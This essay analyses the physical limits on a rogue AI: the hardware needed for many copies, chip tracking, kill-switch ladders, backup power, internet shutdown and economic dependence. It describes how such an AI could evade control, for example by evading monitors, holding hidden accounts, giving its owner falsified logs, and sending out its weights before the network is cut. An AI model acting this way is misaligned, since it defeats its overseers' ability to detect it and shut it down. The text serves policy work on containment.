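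Smaller models are catching up as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At one byte each, its 32 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the memory on one H200. The two models may still differ at other tasks, and the most dangerous abilities may stay with the largest models for some time. But as smaller models improve, any estimate of how many places could run a system with a given level of ability will become too low.

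### One copy or a million

Eight accelerators use roughly as much electricity as eight American homes, so almost any data centre could house them, as could many universities and offices. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China counted 633 large data centres in 2023, which is more than a tenth of the US total, so Stanford HAI's comparison must depend on how data centres are defined.

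Fewer places already have the chips. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, and that the sites it tracked held only 5.2 million of them. If the other 15 million are spread across places that average 10,000 each, which is a guess, there are about 1,500 such places, and any one could run many copies of a trillion-parameter model. Counting every site with even one suitable server would give a higher number, probably a much higher one. Cutting the leading developers off from their own sites would not change the number much, because other companies use much of the world's AI computing capacity. However, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest.

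A million copies, each with its own eight H200s, would need eight million accelerators. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this would be about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. It would also be more than five times the capacity of Colossus 2, so no single site could host them all.

However, a server can work on many tasks at once with one set of weights. If each server handles 40 tasks, with about three gigabytes of the spare memory for each, a million simultaneous tasks need 25,000 servers, or 200,000 accelerators. In Epoch AI's site-by-site table, about 20 sites had reached that size or were due to reach it by early December 2026, nearly all of them in the United States. The number of sites that could host a million copies is therefore about 20 if a copy means a separate piece of work, or none if it means a separate machine.

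The same arithmetic applies to Karnofsky's several hundred million copies. At 40 copies to a server, even 200 million would need 40 million accelerators, about twice the world's stock in March. Karnofsky was imagining a future model trained with far more hardware than anyone had when he wrote, so the shortfall doesn't refute him, but it suggests that his scenario needs several more years of building.

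An AI survives if one copy is running somewhere, but to have influence on the scale that Bostrom and Karnofsky describe, it would probably need a great many copies running fast. One server working on 40 tasks at once is roughly equivalent to the workforce of a small firm. Forty extremely able hackers could do a lot of harm, and some kinds of harm don't require many workers. But running a country's administration, or doing more research than everyone else put together, would require many more copies.

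Location does little to stop the system from surviving, since anyone trying to control it would have to watch thousands of ordinary buildings. It does more to limit the system's influence, because a few companies in one country own most of the large sites. Even this limit is weaker than it looks from a list of 20 sites, because copies that work separately don't have to be in the same place. For them, 1,000 sites with 200 accelerators each would do as well as one site with 200,000. Chips are still scarce overall, but the scarcity is easing. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for another year, the eight million accelerators would fall from 40 percent of the world's stock to 12 percent.

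### Weights that nobody can recall

A model that isn't running needs hardly any hardware. The trillion-parameter file fits on an ordinary external hard drive. When unplugged, the drive uses no electricity and gives off no heat that a satellite could detect. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can list all the drives that hold them.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that this kind of spread could make a model impossible to control. Most of the plans they review therefore rely on securing weights and restricting open release. One possible remedy is to make a model run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for this as low in readiness, meaning that it has no working prototype.

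"Impossible" seems right for recalling published weights but too strong for every other kind of control. Someone with the weights on a hard drive still needs accelerators to run the model, and needs 200,000 of them to run it on the scale described above. Publishing the weights removes the limit on the system's survival but leaves most of the limit on its influence, at least while accelerators are scarce. The limit also works differently if many unconnected people run the same open model for their own purposes. They add to the number of machines where a centralised AI actor could find its own weights already installed, though they are not such an actor themselves.

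### Knowing where the chips are

If the supply of chips limits an AI's influence, a government needs to know where the chips are, and at present nobody knows where all of them are. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. If all of those chips had the memory of an H200, they would be enough to run about 56,000 separate copies of the trillion-parameter model, at eight chips per copy.

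Trade records suggest how chips can become hard to trace. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces other chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods and a grey market is growing beyond what the rules can control.

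Location verification is meant to help. Its most promising form measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 300 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that such a check looks feasible and fairly cheap with software alone.

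Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared this method with four others. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only signal timing and physical inspection passed. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. But CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is often precise enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is running.

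The tool in that headline is Nvidia's own, and the company plans to require location checks from specialised AI cloud firms outside the US, though there is no start date yet. If each of the 100,000 GPUs it covers computed as fast as an H100, they would make up about half a percent of the world's stock in March 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by requiring inspections, statements by companies or signal checks (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia's staff telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, and on 3 December 2026 the chair of the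 Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a group of chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

As a way to limit an AI, the bill has a large gap. The committee version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would leave out chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also notes that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which an operator could predict. Congress designed the bill to stop smuggling to China, which helps explain both features.

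### Training in many cities

Training might not always need a giant site, but *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates it as hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step. The paper rates serving as easier to spread out and says the main reason to keep it near users is to answer them quickly. An AI working on its own projects could tolerate slower answers.

In December 2025 China switched on a computing network that links 40 cities across 1,243 miles, and its operators claim 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl is a vendor in this market, and the efficiency figure means little without knowing what the network was computing. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,243 miles of optical fibre, a long delay for chips that exchange results constantly. Engineers can reduce the effect of this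 delay by letting each site work longer between exchanges.

If this works for the largest models, it weakens the argument that training sites are easy to find. If 100,000 chips were divided among 40 cities, each city would have 2,500 chips, which would use as much power as 2,500 homes. Each site would need only a few megawatts, while Epoch AI generally tracks only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts. The project would still be conspicuous in some ways, because somebody would have to buy $3 billion worth of hardware, at roughly $30,000 a chip (Yudkowsky and Soares's figure for an H100), and the 40 sites would depend on fast links that telecoms companies operate.

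### Computers in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where solar power is plentiful and there are no local residents to object. The computing hardware in orbit is far smaller in scale than the sites in the table above. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. That chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need 13 of them. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

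Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. If the United States registers a satellite, American law applies to it even while it passes over China, and China gets no right to inspect it. The registering state could not easily send anyone to look inside either, so its practical control would come through launch licences, radio frequencies and the ground stations that communicate with the satellite. An operator could look for a state with looser supervision, much as shipowners register ships in countries with looser rules, but would still need some state's permission to launch.

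## Cutting off electricity and network connections

A computer stops when it loses power, and an AI without a network connection can affect only the building it is in. When people talk about unplugging a dangerous AI, they usually mean cutting off its electricity or its network connection. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers. But a very capable system runs on many computers at once, so no single switch would turn it off.

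### Six ways to stop a system

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how American authorities could stop an AI that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges the possible responses in six steps and puts cutting the grid connection last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it could fail |
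|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
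| 5 | Force others to disconnect the network | Firms that carry the traffic, internet exchanges, the site's landlord | Many private firms must act, and one missed route is a problem |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The first two rungs already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and report that agents have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

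Cutting off electricity and network connections is the last resort, needed only if the other measures fail, and the paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. A capable AI could deceive, persuade or threaten people to bring about all four, so they can't be treated as independent. If they were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all four would coincide only once in 10,000 cases.

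Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. In a more extreme case, an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might simply push legal obstacles aside. In the moderate scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model whose weights are not public, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts for itself under the firm's billing arrangements, extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and gives the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong.

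This case is narrow because the agent has to be good enough to fool its owner for weeks and get into hundreds of networks, yet still be running in only one place. A single server can run even a trillion-parameter model, so an agent with money and access to hundreds of organisations might well find another place to run. It could not move if it were unable to read the file that holds its own weights, and a careful developer might have locked that file before licensing the model. The paper accepts the general point that cutting off power or network connections is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

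Even in the middle-range case, the order could fail. The paper's five failure modes include difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, and that the AI might copy itself elsewhere while officials waited for a court order. Legal delay adds to *d*, the AI's head start.

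*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts the options differently, by the level at which a system could be stopped. A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping a system quickly, and refineries and chemical plants have long had them. An AI could have one at many levels, from the chips and buildings up to software and communications. For each level, the CSET researchers ask who has technical control of the switch (the "intervention owner") and what that owner could do with it. The intervention owner does not have to own the AI. For example, a network company might temporarily block a single address or cut the links between many addresses, and a data centre operator might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

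Physical measures are not always blunter than software ones, although the ladder can give that impression. Unplugging one rack might disturb fewer people than disabling a model for all its customers. Before giving an order, someone has to find out where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that it worked. If the AI is running at 50 sites with different owners, they have to do most of this 50 times, and the copies at the last site get the longest warning.

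### Backup power in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had three such events since 2024. PJM, which operates the grid there and across much of the eastern United States, estimates that the first two, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each. Roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power at the same moment in the February 2025 event (Blunt and Hiller, 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*).

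The third incident was much larger. At 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026, part of a transmission line pulled loose from its fitting. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but the disturbance still caused data centres with a combined demand of 2,970 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect about a minute later. Figures in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) imply that the local utility, Dominion, lost 22 percent of its load from one minute to the next.

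Hardly anything happened inside the buildings. In the usual sequence, as Power Magazine describes it, a switch operates within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the computers keep running without dropping a transaction.

These events are good evidence that the changeover works, even at thousands of megawatts. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a utility tried to stop an AI, because nobody cut these data centres off. In 2024, the American Public Power Association reports, the customers' own protective equipment disconnected all of the load, not the utility's. In 2026 the customers were back on the grid within 30 minutes, which doesn't show that they could run on their own for a week.

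How long a data centre can run on its generators depends mainly on fuel. A site with 200,000 chips would need about 20 tank trucks of diesel a day, and police could stop them. If the tanks on site hold enough for two days, cutting off both the grid and the fuel would stop the site on the third day. The government needs the sixth rung only if the fourth has failed, usually because the data centre's operator will not or cannot shut the building down, and such an operator will not turn off the generators either. If the police can get inside, they can switch off the computers directly and don't need the utility.

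Some sites don't rely on the grid. SpaceXAI is powering its expansion with dozens of temporary gas turbines, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026). The gas supplier is the company that could cut off energy to a site like that. Gas is harder than diesel to store in bulk, so a site that gets it by pipeline may have a smaller reserve than one with full diesel tanks.

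The American government also wants backup power. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that the energy department has counted more than 35 gigawatts of it at data centres and industrial sites. During a winter storm, the department authorised three regions to call on it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats uninterrupted computing as a national security priority, because government and defence systems increasingly rely on AI. Each extra battery or generator that protects those systems from an enemy or a storm would also help keep an AI running if the utility cut off its power.

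The Virginia events do suggest that suddenly disconnecting a giant data centre need not damage the grid for everybody else. In July the grid lost about three times the computing load of Colossus 2 without warning. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, although voltage and frequency swung widely and operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. A planned disconnection of one site should be easier to handle, at least on a grid that large.

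### What an AI needs a network for

An AI uses networks to act on the outside world and to coordinate its copies. Cutting a data centre's outside links leaves the machines running, so it destroys nothing and people can reverse it in minutes. The AI inside could keep thinking and could still affect anyone or anything in the building, but it could not spend money, break into computers elsewhere or send instructions to anyone outside.

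It also could not leave. The weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte each come to 8,000 gigabits. Over a link that carries ten gigabits a second, which is modest for a data centre, sending them takes

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. At a hundredth of that speed it takes about 22 hours. Either is well within two days, so if the authorities cut the electricity first and leave the network up, the backup generators give the AI ample time to send its weights somewhere else. They would have to cut the network first, or both at once.

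Copies of an AI that are already running in different places could stay in touch over connections too slow to be useful for spreading to new machines. Sending the weights over a poor satellite link of one megabit a second would take about three months. But an AI that writes 100 words a second produces only about 4,800 bits a second of text, so the same link could carry everything that 200 such copies wrote.

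Distance limits coordination too. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least

5,600 ÷ 200,000 = 0.028 seconds

or 28 milliseconds, to go one way, and 56 milliseconds to go there and back. Real cables are longer than the straight line, and equipment along the route adds more delay. The 28 milliseconds belong to *w*, the waiting time that faster thinking cannot shorten.

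How long a 28-millisecond delay seems depends on how fast the AI thinks. Two people on a call across the Atlantic would hardly notice it. For an AI that thought a million times faster than a human, as in MIRI's comparison, it would be like waiting 28,000 seconds, or nearly eight hours. A question and its answer would take nearly sixteen hours. Inside a building 200 metres long, the same AI would wait the equivalent of one second. It could think as a single mind within the building, but if it were split across the Atlantic, its two halves would be more like separate minds exchanging messages with long delays.

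Signal delay limits how unified a very fast AI could be, but it limits the AI's power less. Two copies with the same weights and aims would often reach the same decision without communicating. Signals are also fast compared with people. A signal through fibre takes a tenth of a second to travel between opposite points on the globe, about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the copies of an AI managing human employees or fighting a human government could exchange many messages in the time it takes a person to finish a sentence.

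### Who holds the hubs

If 100 banks wanted to send each other payment messages directly, they would need 4,950 separate links, but if they all connected to one central service, they would need only 100. This difference helps explain why large networks tend to grow hubs, and whoever controls a hub has a good deal of power over everyone else on the network.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) divides that power into two kinds. Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). A state can do these things only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies used SWIFT's records to find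 organisations funding terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made it cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

Farrell and Newman argued that the United States could compel the companies at the internet's hubs to hand over information, even without its allies' agreement, but had no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies cut off other countries. Monitoring alone would still help a controller notice a problem with an AI.

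By 2026 the American government was also cutting people off from other digital services. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after someone reportedly got around the safeguards on Fable. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, and the government later reversed the order. This was the first time the government had used export controls to take a working AI model off the market. It shows that the third rung of the ladder works when the developer has the only copies and obeys. An AI with open weights running on somebody else's computers would meet neither condition.

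American companies currently hold many of the hubs an AI would use, and American law gives the government power over those companies. The companies can also act on their own. American cloud providers control most of the accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure that foreign governments worry about. Chavez notes that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from the US government.

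Some of the companies at the hubs of these networks are also leading AI developers, which is a problem for the idea that networks would limit a centralised AI actor. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" gains a bargaining advantage from its position in a network, and this definition does not require the actor to be a state. A small group in charge of a large cloud company could read much of what its customers stored there and threaten to cut them off. An AI that ran the company's systems might be able to do the same without the group. Either would still depend on cables, power stations and courts that others control, but many of those others would depend on it too.

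The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye doubted that hubs give one country such lasting power. They expected networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman disagree, and the evidence from SWIFT supports them so far. But Chavez warns that every visible cutoff gives other countries another reason to replace American technology, and the European Commission has already proposed rules that would move sensitive government work to European providers. Volkswagen reacted similarly to Prevent. A government that often uses its hubs against ordinary opponents may control fewer of them when it needs to stop an AI.

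### Shutting down the whole internet

If copies of an AI were already running all over the world, cutting off one building or one country would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such an AI threatened human survival or the continuity of the government. Vermeer doubts all three options he considers: a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one.

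The internet could in principle fail at several levels, including the routing between its networks. Networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and if the largest carriers all withdrew theirs at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these carriers are outside the United States, and the carriers' monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically. A highly capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

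Attacking the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses, looks easier to organise. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites, but an AI could still reach them if it had stored their numerical addresses. Vermeer observes that the system solves a human problem, so losing it may hurt humans more than an advanced AI.

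More than 1,000 exchange points join networks together, and companies run or plan more than 600 undersea cables. A few buildings carry far more traffic than the rest, and Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. He also thinks it is physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful, because satellites and companies' private links would remain. Several of the exchanges are in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the two places where data centres left the grid in July 2026, so cutting the electricity there would not have shut down the exchanges immediately.

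National shutdowns are easier, because a government usually has authority over the companies that connect its country to the rest of the world. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew nearly all their routes in less than an hour, and the shutdown lasted about five days. One provider stayed connected for the first few days, and some Egyptians dialled foreign providers over ordinary telephone lines. These connections were far too limited for a country's normal business, but a single 56-kilobit telephone connection could carry the text written by about eleven of the fast-writing copies described above.

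A global shutdown with similar leaks would make it much harder for an AI to spread and would slow any work that moved a lot of data. People would still have to find and delete the copies already running, and Vermeer points out that they would have to organise the search without the internet. A shutdown would also interrupt payments, public safety systems and the controls of some power and water networks, so the government might not be able to keep it up for long.

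### Electromagnetic pulses and hunter programs

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce this to about 50 volts, and many large data centres probably have this kind of protection. Long power lines, however, pick up far more of the pulse than short wires do. The weapon might therefore wreck the grid but leave the computers intact, and people would need the grid at least as much as the AI would.

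The numbers are discouraging as well. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

with gaps between them to let the atmosphere recover. To other nuclear powers this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could hold at once. If the authorities knew where the important machines were, he says, they would do better to cut the power to those data centres or that region.

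He thinks specialised AI is more promising, though nobody has built it for this purpose. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing time. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would track down and delete the rogue copies. A hunter would need enough independence to beat an opponent that adapts and has no restrictions, but more independence would make it harder for people to control. Its designers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

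The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power. The rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into, while the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres. With the world's largest computing sites still under friendly control, the hunter could run far more copies of itself than the rogue AI could. It would lose this advantage if a pulse had already destroyed the grid or the authorities had already cut power to the data centres. The hunter also needs a network to reach the machines it is supposed to clean. Vermeer suggests using the hunter first, then an internet shutdown to contain whatever survived, and the pulse only as a last resort.

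## Workers, spare parts and the wider economy

A data centre will stop working if nobody maintains it, even if nobody attacks or disconnects it. Its maintenance workers need wages, food and roads, and the parts they fit come from factories with their own suppliers. An AI would be self-sufficient once it could keep itself running and growing without human labour or consent. Until then, an AI that destroyed the human economy would also destroy itself, even if it had no human opponents left.

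### A year without people

If everyone who works directly or indirectly for one of the four data centres in the opening example stopped on 1 January, the power grid would probably fail within days, because its operators have to balance supply and demand from minute to minute. The data centre would then run on its generators until the diesel was gone. With its own solar farm it would last longer, but it would still need cooling. Accelerators turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and they must shut down within minutes if the cooling pumps stop. Pumps, fans and filters wear out over months or years. A large transformer can last for decades, but if one burns out, a replacement can take more than a year to arrive even when the economy is working normally.

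Chips fail too, and very few firms can make new ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build, and both firms rely on many suppliers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that no country could make semiconductors entirely by itself without a massive short-term loss of productivity. If the United States stopped trading, it might have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips. An AI with a few data centres and no factories would be in a far worse position than the United States.

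### How fast the chips would fail

If a constant share of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number still working after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the yearly failure rate. Half of them are left after ln 2 ÷ λ years. At a rate of 9 percent a year, that is

0.693 ÷ 0.09 = 7.7 years

A site that began with 200,000 accelerators, enough for a million simultaneous tasks, would have 100,000 after 7.7 years and about 81,000 after ten.

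The 9 percent figure is close to what Meta saw in a heavily used cluster. In 2024 the company reported what had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days it counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory, or 220 in all:

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) = 0.09 a year

The rate of permanent failure may be well below 9 percent, because some of those chips probably worked again after a repair or a restart, and an AI could run its chips more gently to make them last. But 54 days of data can't show how chips behave in their eighth year, and old electronics usually fail more often.

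An AI that could manage with fewer chips would have a reserve that ran down slowly. If it needs at least N_min of them, the reserve lasts

*s* = ln(N₀ ÷ N_min) ÷ λ

At a constant failure rate, an AI that had 200,000 chips and needed only 20,000 would have enough for almost 26 years. If it could gather all of the world's roughly 20 million chips and needed 200,000, it would have enough for 51 years, though the failure rate can't be relied on to stay constant for that long. In either case, the existing chips would last for years after the last chip factory closed.

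### The scarcest input

Spare chips are useless without electricity, so for each thing an AI needs, we have to ask whether replacing it would take longer than the reserves last. This is the earlier comparison between *r* and *s*, except that an economic collapse can cut off supplies without anyone noticing the AI or deciding to withhold anything. The figures in this table are invented, except for the 7.7 years.

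| Input | Reserve lasts | Time for the AI to arrange its own supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 days | 180 days | The AI stops on day three |
| Pumps and fans | 1 year | 90 days | No interruption |
| Chips | 7.7 years | 4 years | No interruption |

This AI would stop on the third day, even though its reserves last longer on average (2.9 years) than a replacement takes (1.6 years). The four years assumed for replacing chips is also optimistic. The United States took that long to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, and rubber is much easier to make than chips.

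Production follows the same rule. If each unit of output needs an amount *a*₁ of one input, *a*₂ of another and so on, and the available supplies are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, then

output = the smallest of *x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, made this calculation for humanoid robots. The world produces about 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots could use. But it produces only about 3 million planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and each humanoid in their design needs six:

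3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Extra cameras would not raise that number at all, and reaching it would mean leaving every other buyer of these gearboxes with none.

A shortage like this doesn't have to last. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, and designers could also build simpler robots. A shortage of advanced chips would be much harder to fix, because the machines that make them and the people who understand those machines are both scarce.

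### Hanson on the division of labour

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people who write about the future tend to forget how much everyone depends on everyone else. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) he listed several examples, including space colonies, household machines that can make anything, and an AI project that suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. In each, one part of the economy needs unusually little from the others. Hanson argued that a worldwide division of labour had made people rich and that they would not soon give it up. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anybody wants to build one there. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small connected groups also improve and stay far ahead.

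According to this argument, an AI project's advances would usually depend on advances everywhere else. A project that improved only its own software would soon need better chips, tools and materials, which other people make. It could outgrow everyone else only if progress in its own field depended on almost nothing outside that field and was also enough to take over the world.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. Hanson argued that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build the equipment for a takeover unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that a socially skilled AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that laboratories already ordered custom proteins by mail. Hanson doubted that a few mail-order proteins would be enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are fairly general molecular factories that can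 copy themselves. Hanson answered that this would take extreme intelligence, since the AI would have to know how to turn those proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Hanson put the chance of one AI project going suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

In later versions of the argument, Hanson relied more on the history of innovation. In 2010 he compared a mind to a city. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised. But cities work well by getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a new one that suddenly outclasses all the others. In 2011 he cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In 2013 he added that growth had made only three sudden, lasting jumps in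 the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Better ways of sharing innovations seemed to explain all three, and the gains had been more evenly spread each time.

Hanson's forecasting record is mixed. He was right that capable AI would need vast amounts of knowledge and hardware. But he expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a person in conversation, and large language models are single programs that do this. His point about factories has held up better, since AI developers still buy their chips from the same few firms as everybody else. But it is incomplete, because a project can pull ahead without isolating itself. It can buy whatever the world sells and keep its own best technology private, giving up only the money it could have made by selling that technology.

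### How fast an economy of robots could grow

In Hanson's economy, people supply each other. If machines could do every job in the supply chain, it could grow without people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast it could grow. He assumes no new technology except artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that such an AI could also operate robots.

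His method uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting might include electricity, ore and machining. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow by reinvesting its output. Binder took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced the workers with robots and chips. He found that physical output could double about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, and because many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them.

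Even a tenfold increase in the price of robots would change the estimate little. Allowing for construction time, output still doubles in well under two years. It doubles every 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output, and about every two years if it gives up fossil fuels. Growth would be slower at the start, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

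People might still have to do a few tasks. Binder argues that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they replaced could all move to the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That follows only if those workers can do the twentieth task. If it required specialized skills, such as aligning the mirrors in a chipmaking machine, the extra workers would not help much.

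A related weakness is that the tables divide the economy into only 402 industries, so a machine that only one company can build is hidden in the total for its industry. More importantly, an entire economy doubles every year in Binder's model, with all its industries in roughly the right proportions. This fits Hanson's view better than it first appears to, because an AI project that owned some data centres and a robot factory would have only a few of the 402 industries and would have to buy from the others.

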